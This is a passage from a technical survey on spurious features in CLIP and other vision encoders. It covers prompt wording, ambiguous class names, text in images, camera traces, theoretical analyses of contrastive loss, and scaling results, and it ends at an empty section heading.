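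The researchers' choice of test pictures affects this comparison. They found the failures by looking for pictures that prompts scored too highly, which puts prompts at a disadvantage. But the test of spurious visual cues also includes 50 known ImageNet artefacts, which favor prompts because a linear classifier can learn them from ImageNet's labelled pictures and a prompt can't.

A second experiment avoids most of this problem because it compares prompts only with each other. The table shows how much AUROC changed when the researchers put the class name into templates such as "an image of a ...", used ImageNet's longer class descriptions, or did both. The ± values are standard errors.

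| Kind of failure | Templates | Longer description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| several meanings | +0.020 ± 0.032 | +0.135 ± 0.028 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
| compound nouns | −0.001 ± 0.022 | +0.060 ± 0.020 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| text in the picture | +0.063 ± 0.033 | +0.068 ± 0.038 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
| spurious visual cues | −0.002 ± 0.011 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

Better-worded prompts helped with names and visible text but had no measurable effect on reliance on spurious visual cues, which is good evidence that these are different kinds of failure. These prompts did not mention the spurious cue, though, so other prompts might still reduce a visual shortcut. In 2023, prompts that named suitable backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

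A linear classifier trained to detect melanoma from the embeddings of WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for skin images, learned to treat a red tint as a sign that a lesion was harmless. Making the test pictures redder lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier probably learned this rule from the labelled data, but confirming that would require classifying the same pictures with prompts.

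### Class names with two meanings or two parts

A text encoder gives the prompt "crane" a single embedding, which has to cover both the bird and the machine. Suppose pictures of the two have embeddings $u_{\text{bird}}$ and $u_{\text{machine}}$, of length one and at right angles to each other. If captions use the word equally often for both, a natural compromise is

$$w_{\text{crane}}=\frac{u_{\text{bird}}+u_{\text{machine}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

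Both pictures then have a similarity of about 0.71 with the prompt, so the scores don't show which crane the user wants. A longer description moves the prompt's embedding towards the bird, which fits the large improvement in the table above.

CLIP can make errors with a compound name such as "Egyptian cat" because a picture matches only one part of the name. The "baby pacifier" result may be partly this kind of error.

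These errors come from using text to define the classes and aren't shortcuts in the strict sense. Matching a picture of a construction machine with the word "crane" is correct in one sense of the word, but it counts as an error if the dataset uses another. Label-trained classifiers don't have this problem because they learn each class from examples, and image-only encoders have no class names. A linear classifier on the same CLIP embeddings can also avoid these errors.

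In 2022 Singla and colleagues suggested that text might be an additional source of spurious errors in zero-shot CLIP. *From What to How* supports this for names and visible words, but it doesn't explain CLIP's sensitivity to noise in the area around an object, which Singla and colleagues had measured.

### Words in the picture

CLIP's training rewards reading the text in images. If a poster advertises a jazz concert and its caption contains the same words, a model that can read the poster can more easily pick the right caption from the batch. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) traces CLIP's ability to spot text to such "parrot captions", which repeat words visible in the picture.

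CLIP's ability to read text in images causes errors when the words name something other than the object shown. A mug with the word "crane" on it could match the prompt "crane" even though it shows neither a bird nor a machine. The 2025 analysis of CLIP's components found components in ViT-L/14 that respond to image captions, watermarks, car logos and the letter O. Longer prompts reduced the errors, probably because a few letters in the picture then match a smaller part of the prompt.

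Label-trained networks can also use writing as a cue, but only if it correlates with a class in their training data. Pictures of cardboard boxes often carry watermarks, for example, and a network can learn the watermark as a visual pattern without reading it. CLIP can connect a written word with a class because many of the web captions it trained on repeat text from the image, so language supervision is the likely source of this error. An image-only encoder may still represent letters as shapes, but nothing in its training links them to class names.

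### Traces of the camera

Some cues are almost invisible to people. JPEG compression, resizing and the camera leave small patterns in the pixels. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) showed that these patterns affect which images an encoder treats as similar. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause. They suspected that encoders learn these patterns because different subjects tend to come with different cameras and settings.

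To measure the effect of JPEG compression, they classified each ImageNet test picture by its most similar training pictures. In one arrangement, training pictures of the correct class had the same compression settings as the test picture, and all others had different settings. In the other arrangement, they swapped this, so that only pictures of the wrong classes matched the test picture's settings. The difference in accuracy shows how far compression distracts the encoder from the content:

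$$\Delta=\lvert A_{\text{correct class matches}}-A_{\text{wrong classes match}}\rvert$$

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, the difference was 2.7 points. A similar test with pictures from smartphones and digital cameras gave a difference of 3.5 points. Both effects are small compared with those of babies or unusual backgrounds, even though the tests align the traces with the right or wrong answers by design.

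Topics and camera settings are also correlated in the kind of data CLIP is trained on. Stojnić and colleagues examined about 40 million web images from a LAION collection that still had their camera data, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Pictures of football, for example, used longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test whether this correlation matters, they trained CLIP models from scratch on three sets of 6.4 million images in which its strength was 0.17, 0.26 or 0.40, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Camera settings interfered most with the models trained on the set with the strongest correlation.

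A parallel experiment with ImageNet labels had the same outcome. The researchers gave each class its own JPEG setting and varied how many of the class's images used that setting. As this correlation grew stronger, the network became more sensitive to JPEG compression, as well as to resizing and the make of the camera. An encoder can learn to use these traces from either captions or class labels, so the effect is not specific to language supervision.

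Stojnić and colleagues found that, among the released encoders they tested, CLIP-style models and a label-trained ConvNeXt were the most sensitive to the camera used, while image-only encoders such as DINOv2 were less so. Their explanation is that image-only encoders aren't trained to predict labels or captions, so a correlation between cameras and subjects helps them less.

DINOv2's training also changes colors, converts pictures to grayscale and blurs them, which can hide the traces. When Stojnić and colleagues added these changes to the training of the label-supervised ResNet-50, the effect of compression fell from 2.7 to 1.4 points and that of the camera from 3.5 to 1.6. Some of DINOv2's advantage may therefore come from these changes, which could also be used in training CLIP.

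### Associations that nobody had listed

Most tests look for a cue that someone already suspects, or start from a list of classes and measure errors. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, wanted to find unexpected associations without labelled data. They used one model to write a caption for each picture in a collection and another to extract the objects and descriptions from the captions. CLIP then ranked the pictures by their similarity to a query such as "person". For each item $e$, they compared how often it appeared among the top-ranked pictures and in the whole collection:

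$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

A value of 0.10 means that the item is 10 percentage points more common among the top pictures.

The captions may be wrong, but such errors need not change the direction of the result. If the captioning model mentions an item in a fraction $\alpha$ of the pictures that contain it and a fraction $\beta$ of those that don't, the expected measurement is

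$$E[\Delta_{\text{measured}}]=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

With $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 7 points. This calculation assumes that the captioning model is equally accurate on the top-ranked pictures and the rest. If it detects ties more often in formal portraits, and CLIP also ranks formal portraits higher, the measured difference for ties could be misleading.

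Parent and colleagues searched FairFace, a collection of face photographs, for "person". Every picture shows a person, so a neutral ranking would not favor any group. With CLIP ViT-B/16, descriptions of Asian men were 6.9 points more common among the top pictures, and descriptions of Asian women were 5.7 points more common. For AIMv2, another vision-language model, the differences were 16.9 and 18.7 points. Smiling was 12.3 points more common among the top pictures for AIMv2 but 8.7 points less common for a LAION-trained CLIP ViT-L/14, so even the direction of such associations can differ between models.

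To check that the associations weren't specific to FairFace, they repeated the search on a second collection of faces. The direction was the same for 14 of the 15 associations they could compare, but some were much smaller. For example, CLIP ViT-B/16's preference for pictures with shirts fell from 6.1 to 0.4 points.

They also tested whether the method could find a cue they had planted. They turned a random half of a set of television pictures gray and used CLIP ViT-B/16 to search for "expensive" ones. None of the top 20 pictures was gray. If color made no difference, the chance of this would be about one in a million. Because the gray pictures were chosen at random, this is direct evidence that CLIP associates color with "expensive".

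In a broader test, Parent and colleagues used each picture's similarity to the names of the 16 most over- or underrepresented items to predict which pictures CLIP would rank in the top 5%. The average AUROC over six queries was 0.93, compared with 0.79 for the best alternative they could apply to all six. But this doesn't prove the items are spurious. For example, similarity to "bracelet" helps predict similarity to "jewelry" because the words are related, and a bracelet is jewelry.

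*SPELUNKA* therefore produces a list of associations, and people still have to decide which ones are harmful. It also can't show whether image-only encoders have the same associations, because it needs a text query. A comparable test could rank pictures by their similarity to a set of example photographs, which would work for CLIP, DINOv2 and label-trained encoders.

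## Why does training on captions leave spurious features in CLIP?

CLIP's loss rewards the use of any visible detail that helps match an image with its caption, and the background often helps. Two theories use almost the same mathematical model of this but reach different conclusions. In one, training on captions makes a classifier much less dependent on the background than training on class labels does. In the other, CLIP misclassifies most images with an unusual background. They disagree mainly because they assume different strengths for the background signal, but the amount of information the captions contain about the object also matters.

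### What the loss rewards

If the encoders are flexible enough, the contrastive loss is lowest when the score of each image-caption pair equals, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{p(\text{image},\text{caption})}{p(\text{image})\,p(\text{caption})}$$

This measures how much more often the image and the caption occur together than they would by chance. Suppose water appears in 10% of all images but in 80% of those with "duck" in the caption. For an encoder that detects only water, a duck caption is eight times as likely when water is present as it is overall, which adds log 8, or about 2.1, to the score. At CLIP's scale of 100, that is 0.02 in cosine similarity, enough to reverse many zero-shot predictions.

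Water in the background helps an encoder match a picture to the word "duck" when the duck is small, blurred or partly hidden, though it adds no further evidence when the duck is plainly visible. Many captions also name the scenery, and the encoder has to represent the pond to match "ducks on a pond" with the right picture. Discarding all backgrounds would therefore raise the loss.

The text encoder can learn the same association. *SAGE* argues that if most landbirds in the training data appear on land, the embedding of "a photo of a landbird" may align with land backgrounds instead of the features that define landbirds. The prompt would then match images of forests more closely, even though it doesn't mention forests.

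A different kind of shortcut can arise when several captions in a batch fit the same image. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, studied this in chest X-rays, where many reports make the same statements, such as "no pleural effusion". The loss counts only one report as correct for each image. Suppose $m$ reports in the batch fit an image equally well, and the model already gives each of them a probability of $1/m$. Any cue that raises only the score of the paired report then lowers the loss at a rate of

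$$1-\frac{1}{m}$$

With ten fitting reports, the rate is 0.9, even though the cue has no medical meaning. In one model, accuracy at locating enlarged hearts fell from 39.4% to 21.3% late in training while the loss kept improving, and the model's attention moved from the heart to markers and medical devices.

Gao and colleagues expect this effect to nearly vanish for web captions, because few fit more than one image, so it probably doesn't explain why CLIP associates ducks with water. Captions do name or imply water, so the loss rewards encoding it even when every caption fits only its own image.

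### A model with one object and one background

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, introduced the mathematical framework, and Wang and colleagues adapted it in 2024 to explain their CounterAnimal results. Each image has a class $y$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a background $a$, which is also 1 or −1 and equals $y$ with probability $p$. The image contains a core feature and a spurious feature:

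$$z_{\text{core}}\sim N(y,\sigma_{\text{core}}^2),\qquad z_{\text{spu}}\sim N(\mu a,\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2)$$

For example, $y$ might distinguish cows from camels, and $a$ might distinguish grass from sand. The core feature has a mean of 1 or −1, so $\mu$ is the strength of the background relative to the object. The variance $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$ measures how much animals of the same class vary. In the basic version of the model, the caption contains both features in full.

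Both encoders are linear, with weight matrices $W_I$ and $W_T$. The loss is a simplified version of CLIP's, without the softmax. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$ among $n$ pairs, it is

$$L=\frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\big[(s_{ij}-s_{ii})+(s_{ji}-s_{ii})\big]+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert W_I^\top W_T\rVert_F^2$$

The first part rewards high similarities for true pairs and low ones for false pairs. The second part stops the weights from growing without limit.

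With enough data, the similarity between an image with features $z$ and a text with features $z'$ is proportional to $z^\top C z'$, where $C$ contains the average products of image features and text features over the training pairs. In this model,

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 & \mu(2p-1)\\ \mu(2p-1) & \mu^2+\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2\end{pmatrix}$$

The two off-diagonal entries create the shortcut. Cows usually stand on grass, so an image feature for grass often occurs with a text feature for "cow", which makes these entries positive.

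The prompt for a class names the object but no background, so its features are $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$. The classifier therefore predicts class 1 whenever

$$(1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2)\,z_{\text{core}}+\mu(2p-1)\,z_{\text{spu}}>0$$

Even though the prompt doesn't mention grass, grass in the image counts as evidence for a cow.

### The theorem of Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues assume that the correlation $p$ is close to 1, that the core feature varies more than the spurious one, and that the inputs have at least about as many dimensions as there are training pairs. They also assume a strong background:

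$$\mu\ge 1+\frac{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2}{2}$$

They then prove that, with high probability and up to terms that vanish with more data, the zero-shot error on images where object and background conflict is at least $1-\Phi(\kappa_1)$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and

$$\kappa_1=\frac{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2)^2\sigma_{\text{core}}^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}}$$

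On images where they agree, the accuracy is at least $1-\Phi(\kappa_2)$. The formula for $\kappa_2$ has the same denominator and the numerator $-2\mu p-\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$.

With a core variance of 1, a spurious mean of 2, a spurious standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.95, the numerator of $\kappa_1$ is 3 − 3.8 = −0.8 and the denominator is $\sqrt{4+1.96}$, or about 2.44. This gives $\kappa_1\approx-0.33$ and an error of at least 63% on conflicting images. For agreeing images, $\kappa_2\approx-1.97$, so the accuracy is at least 97.5%.

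The printed proof uses two values that do not match the definition of the data. It uses $2\mu p-1$ for the off-diagonal entries of $C$, where the definition gives $\mu(2p-1)$, and it gives the background of a conflicting image a mean of −1 instead of $-\mu$. With the corrected values, the error in the example is 77%. As $p$ approaches 1, the correction lowers the average margin on conflicting images by $(\mu-1)^2$, so the published bound still holds but is loose.

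The assumption about $\mu$ carries the result. The next table varies $\mu$, keeps the other numbers from the example, and uses the corrected calculation.

| Spurious mean $\mu$ | Error when object and background conflict | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 97% |
| 2 | 77% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 99% | over 99.9% |

At $\mu=1.5$, the smallest value the theorem allows here, the classifier does no better than chance on conflicting images. When the object and background are equally strong, it gets 70% of them right.

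Wang and colleagues justify a large $\mu$ on the grounds that the background takes up much of the picture. This is plausible for a distant bird but less so for a close-up. It also fits the COVAR results, in which shrinking the object raised the share of errors due to the background. But nobody has measured $\mu$ for real web images. The theorem therefore shows that captions can leave a strong shortcut, but not how often they do.

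### When captions help

Xue and colleagues (2023) assumed that object and background have the same strength, $\mu=1$. They proved that, with a core variance of 1 and an almost perfect correlation, the caption-trained model correctly classifies at least 69% of conflicting images and 81% of all test images, half of which are conflicting. No classifier can exceed about 84% in this setting because the two classes overlap.

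For comparison, a 2020 theorem by Sagawa and colleagues implies that a linear classifier trained on labels has an accuracy of at most one third on conflicting images and at most two thirds overall. For such a classifier, the differences between cows are noise, and plain green grass is a more reliable sign of the class. When captions describe each cow, the model can match those differences to the text, so the variance adds to the weight of the core feature.

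Wang and colleagues' theorem has no such comparison with labels. One yardstick is the classifier with the highest possible accuracy on the training distribution. If the background is clearly recognisable and $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$, this classifier predicts the class from

$$2z_{\text{core}}+a\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At a correlation of 0.95, the background contributes ±2.9, and the classifier gets about 68% of conflicting images wrong. With $\mu=1$, the background is harder to recognise and the error is slightly lower, but still above 60%.

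The caption-trained model has an error of 30% when $\mu=1$ and 77% when $\mu=2$, so it is much more robust than this yardstick when the background is weak and somewhat less robust when it is strong. The background's influence never exceeds 2.9 in the yardstick, but it grows with $\mu^2$ in the caption-trained model. The two theories therefore don't contradict each other, and Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't prove that captions are worse than labels.

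#### How much the captions tell about the object

The advantage also depends on how much detail the captions give about the object. If only a fraction $\pi$ of them describe the individual animal and the rest just name its class, the weight on the core feature falls from $1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$ to $1+\pi\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$. (Xue and colleagues' printed theorem has $\pi^2$, but their definition of the captions gives $\pi$. More detail helps either way.) With $\mu=1$ and the other numbers from the example, accuracy on conflicting images is 70% if all captions are detailed, 65% if half are, and 54% if none are.

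More detail about the background doesn't affect accuracy in this model, because it changes only the bottom right entry of $C$, and a prompt that mentions no background never uses that entry.

The shortcut also remains when the captions leave out the background. If each caption names only the class, as a label would, the image feature for grass still occurs with the text feature for "cow", and its weight is still $\mu(2p-1)$.

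#### What one class can teach about another

Xue and colleagues describe a second advantage of captions. Pictures of trees mostly show green leaves, but a picture of a wolf may have a bare tree in the background. If the caption mentions the bare tree, the model can learn that trees need not be green. A classifier trained on the label "wolf" gets no information about the tree from that label.

To formalise this, they use $2m$ classes, with one core and one spurious feature for each pair of classes. In its own class, the core feature has strength 1 and the spurious feature has strength $\alpha$. Both also appear by chance in other classes, independently of each other and at a fraction $\beta$ of their usual strength. In training, the spurious feature always agrees with the class. If the captions mention everything, the model reaches 100% accuracy on test data without this correlation as long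 as

$$\beta^2m>\frac{\alpha^2(1+\beta)}{1-\beta}-1+\beta^2$$

For $\beta=1/3$, this requires more than 128 classes if the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature, and more than 3,584 if it is ten times as strong. Web data easily has that many subjects, but real backgrounds don't vary independently of objects across all of them.

Captions must also mention these incidental details often enough. With $\beta=1/3$, $\alpha=2$ and 254 classes, the model reaches 100% accuracy if captions mention each incidental feature more than half the time, but at most 50% if they mention it less often. The jump is this sharp because the setting is simplified and noise-free, but it illustrates why short captions that name only the main subject could lose the benefit.

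### Experiments with captions and colors

Xue and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits on colored backgrounds. The model had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In training, 99.5% of the images in each class had that class's usual background color, either blue or red, in one of three shades. The captions were vectors that could specify the exact digit and shade or only their general categories. When the captions specified the exact digit often enough, the model was more robust than one trained on labels. How often they specified the exact shade made almost no difference, as the theory predicts.

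They also trained small networks on top of frozen encoders, using two collections of captioned photographs, and tested them on six altered versions of ImageNet. At equal accuracy on ordinary images, the models trained with CLIP's loss did better on the altered ones. Replacing the captions with class names made them less robust. In a separate experiment with encoders trained from scratch, robustness also fell when the loss no longer contrasted images and captions of the same class. However, absolute accuracy on altered images was about the same for both kinds of training, because the CLIP models did worse on ordinary images.

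Wang and colleagues' main experiment, published in 2024, seems to show the opposite. They built ColoredCOCO, a dataset of nine object classes on colored backgrounds. In training, 80% of the images in each class had the background color assigned to that class. In the test, each class appeared on the other eight classes' colors, so a classifier that used only color would get every image wrong.

They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP models on these images in three ways. The first two used CLIP's own loss, one with captions that named only the object and the other with captions that also named the background color. The third added a small classification network to the image encoder and trained both on labels. The table shows accuracy in percent.

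| Encoder | Fine-tuning | Usual colors | Changed colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | none (zero-shot) | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| RN50 | captions with object | 95.7 | 0.8 |
| RN50 | captions with object and color | 94.1 | 0.2 |
| RN50 | labels | 94.4 | 5.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | none (zero-shot) | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | captions with object | 97.9 | 21.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | captions with object and color | 97.1 | 1.7 |
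| ViT-B/16 | labels | 94.8 | 1.3 |

All three kinds of fine-tuning removed most of the accuracy on changed colors. Five of the six fine-tuned models scored below the 11% expected from guessing, and naming the color in the captions didn't help. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's loss gives no real gain in robustness over ordinary fine-tuning. The exception is the ViT-B/16 trained on captions that named only the object. It scored 21.0%, which is still poor but much higher than the 1.3% it scored when trained on labels.

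The zero-shot models lost less than 2 points, so CLIP hardly relied on plain background colors before fine-tuning. It learned this shortcut from the new correlation in the fine-tuning data.

To rule out a weak text encoder as the cause, Wang and colleagues ran another test on colored digits, replacing the captions with exact codes for the digit class and the color. This turns CLIP's loss into two classification tasks, one for the digit class and one for the color. The results were nearly the same as when training on labels. In one setting with two classes, both methods scored about 50% on digits with the usual colors reversed. With ten classes, the caption method scored 48% and the label method 52%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

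These experiments don't refute Xue and colleagues, who predict that captions have little or no advantage over labels when they don't describe what individual objects look like. None of the captions in these experiments did so. For example, "A photo of a car in red background" gives the class and the background color but not what the car looks like. A direct test would fine-tune CLIP on ColoredCOCO with detailed descriptions of the objects and compare the results with those for short captions.

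Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, used photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds, each with ten detailed captions that described the bird's appearance but not its species or the background. They trained one copy of a Vision Transformer on class labels and another to generate the captions through a mostly frozen language model. They then fine-tuned both in the same way to classify species.

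The role of the background was measured by computing how strongly each part of an image influenced the prediction and adding up the share that fell outside the bird. This share was smaller for the network trained on captions, which relied more on parts such as the beak and wings but was no more accurate at recognising species.

This supports the idea that describing the object directs an encoder towards core features, but it is indirect evidence for CLIP because the network learned to write captions rather than match them to images. Kibria and Lafond also didn't test on birds against unusual backgrounds, so a smaller background share may not mean higher accuracy on those images. Training a third network on captions that also describe the background would show whether omitting the background from the captions caused the difference.

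### Why the background stays in the embedding but can come out

In the linear model, the score is the sum of an object term and a background term. Real encoders are nonlinear, so in principle they could ignore the water whenever the duck is clearly visible. But Zaazou and Thomas showed with their additivity scores that CLIP's embeddings behave more like the sum of an object part and a background part than the embeddings of label-trained or image-only encoders do.

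CLIP is still far from perfectly additive. Its score of 0.82 is a cosine similarity, so about a third of the embedding's squared length lies outside the direction of the sum. That share is about a sixth for SigLIP 2 and more than half for DINOv2. Large Vision Transformers scored almost the same as the base-size ones.

Captions may explain this structure. A caption such as "ducks on a pond" names more than one thing in the picture, and the image embedding has to match all of them through a single dot product. A sum of a duck vector and a pond vector does this well. Zaazou and Thomas also found that the text encoders combine words almost as if they added up a vector for each word.

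With an additive embedding, the score for a class with text embedding $w$ splits into two parts:

$$w\cdot x\approx w\cdot v_{\text{object}}+w\cdot v_{\text{background}}$$

The second part is the same whether the object is clear or blurred, so the background keeps its influence even when the model doesn't need it. This influence causes errors if the class embeddings also contain some background information, as *SAGE* suggests for "landbird".

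The same structure makes the background easier to remove. Suppose an image of a waterbird scores 0.015 higher for "waterbird" than for "landbird" when the background is water, but 0.005 lower when it is land. If the embedding is additive, the bird contributes 0.005 to both margins, while water adds 0.010 and land subtracts 0.010. Without the background's contribution, the model would classify the bird correctly in both places. Swapping water for land would also shift the margin by the same amount for every other bird, so a correction learned from a few species would work for the rest. A single correction would not be enough if the background's effect varied from bird to bird.

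Zaazou and Thomas demonstrated this by pasting the same object onto $K$ random backgrounds and averaging the embeddings:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}x_k\approx v_{\text{object}}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_{\text{background}}^{(k)}$$

As $K$ grows, the last term approaches the average background, which is the same for every object and so can't help distinguish classes. The term's variance fell in proportion to $1/K$, as expected for independent backgrounds. The averaged embeddings also became more similar to the object's text and less similar to the background texts. Zaazou and Thomas then used such averages as targets for training an image encoder.

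Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) give further evidence that backgrounds have their own directions in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*. They split a set of image embeddings into orthogonal directions and rotated these so that each image depended strongly on only a few of them. The resulting directions often correspond to recognisable concepts. Before interpreting the directions, they tested whether the embeddings had any preferred directions, and found that those of ImageNet photographs clearly did, while those of random noise images did not. On a standard dataset for spurious correlations, removing the directions for background concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 22.6%.

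High additivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. DINOv2 had the lowest score, yet a linear classifier trained on its embeddings did well on Waterbirds even with biased data. CLIP has large zero-shot gaps despite its high score. Zaazou and Thomas note that their approach requires the spurious feature to be a separate part of the picture, so it would not work on CelebA.

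## Do larger models, more data or filtered data reduce the gaps?

Larger CLIP models, and models trained on strictly filtered data, usually get more images right when the surroundings are unusual, but it is less clear whether they rely less on the surroundings. Two studies reach different conclusions about size, though they disagree less than their main findings suggest. The 2024 CounterAnimal study found that size helps, while a 2026 study of 194 models found that it doesn't help once an image contains two misleading cues.

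### The case for data over language

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined why CLIP loses so little accuracy on altered versions of ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the test set, CLIP lost about 6 percentage points, while most ImageNet models lost 12. The possible causes were the size of the training set, the mix of images in it, the captions, the prompts and the contrastive loss.

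"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" introduced ImageNet-Captions, a set of 463,622 captioned photographs, to isolate the effect of captions. A ResNet-50 trained with the captions and another trained with class labels for the same photographs had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained model from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

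Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing most of the language from data on which CLIP does become robust. They trained an encoder on 15 million Flickr photographs without text, then fine-tuned it to classify the 1.7 million whose title or description contained exactly one ImageNet class name. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the altered versions. A CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, so they also ruled out dataset size and concluded that the more diverse mix of images makes CLIP robust.

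These were weak models, and the one trained on ImageNet-Captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. Crabbé and colleagues' results from the same year, also obtained with ImageNet-Captions, agree with those of Fang and colleagues.

If the images matter most, the reason could be trivial, because a web collection may contain near copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this on about 200 million LAION images plus the ImageNet training set. They removed every LAION image $x$ that was closer to some test image $t$ than any ImageNet training image is:

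$$s(t,x)>\max_{x'\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t,x')$$

Filtering by the cosine similarity $s$ of CLIP image embeddings removed 8.3 million training images that closely matched ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings. A CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on the remaining images scored 44.8% on the drawings, compared with 50.2% before the removal. A model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. The closest matches therefore account for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage, although many less similar drawings remained in the training data.

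In 2024 Wang and colleagues cited this work as a reason to distrust the altered versions of ImageNet, because CLIP's training data overlap with them. That reading is selective, since removing the overlap reduced performance so little. Their other objection, that researchers designed these test sets around ImageNet models, is stronger.

### Size and data on CounterAnimal

The table shows the accuracy of CLIP models on CounterAnimal's easy and hard backgrounds, in percent. The last column is the drop in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies.

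| Image encoder | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7 | 73.1 | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| ViT-g/14 | LAION-2B | 86.8 | 73.3 | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 | 2.5 |
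| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 | 2.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 | 2.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 2.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp | 80.4 | 64.2 | 16.1 | 2.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN | 90.8 | 80.6 | 10.2 | 2.4 |

For models trained on LAION-2B, the drop shrinks from 20.0 points with the smallest encoder to 10.6 with the largest. Training on five times as much LAION data reduces the drop by only 1 or 2 points, and the choice of backgrounds probably inflates even this difference by exaggerating the drops of the LAION-400M models. For the same encoder, training on DataComp or DFN instead of LAION-2B reduces the drop by 4 to 7 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger encoders and better data help, but that more data alone does not.

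A smaller drop may only reflect higher accuracy, however. If $e$ and $h$ are the accuracies on easy and hard photographs, the odds ratio is

$$\text{OR}=\frac{e/(1-e)}{h/(1-h)}$$

For the LAION-2B ViT-B/16, the odds of a correct answer are 2.7 to 1 on easy photographs and 1.1 to 1 on hard ones, a ratio of 2.4. For ViT-bigG/14, they are 7.0 to 1 and 3.3 to 1, a ratio of 2.1. The drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs is half as large for ViT-bigG/14, but the odds ratio is only slightly lower, and it lies between 2.1 and 2.5 for every model in the table.

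This is roughly what would happen if the hard photographs weakened the evidence by the same amount for all these models, but the better models recognised the animal more clearly to begin with. The ratio is a crude measure because the accuracies are averages over 45 very different classes. Wang and colleagues also compared the models by effective robustness, which did not change their conclusions. Accuracy on hard photographs still rises from 53% to 77% with encoder size, a large practical gain.

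### UrbanCars and its eight groups

Sarridis and colleagues tested their 194 models on CelebA and on UrbanCars, which Li, Evtimov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The task in UrbanCars is to tell urban cars from country cars. Each picture is a collage of a car, a second object and a background. The background is an urban or a country scene, and the second object is also typical of one or the other, such as a traffic light or a cow. Two kinds of car, two backgrounds and two kinds of object give eight groups:

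| Background | Second object | Urban car | Country car |
|---|---|---|---|
| urban | urban | both cues match | both cues conflict |
| urban | country | object conflicts | background conflicts |
| country | urban | background conflicts | object conflicts |
| country | country | both cues conflict | both cues match |

Sarridis and colleagues avoided the words "urban" and "country" in the prompts by naming types of car: compact, sports and sedan for urban cars, and truck, jeep and pickup for country cars.

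They then computed Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A value of 1 means the larger model always scores higher, and 0 means there is no such trend.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

ImageNet accuracy is also a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy (WGA) on UrbanCars. A SigLIP model with 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet had a WGA of 86.4%, while a MetaCLIP 2 model with 83.0% had a WGA of 31.2%.

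### Why the studies disagree about size

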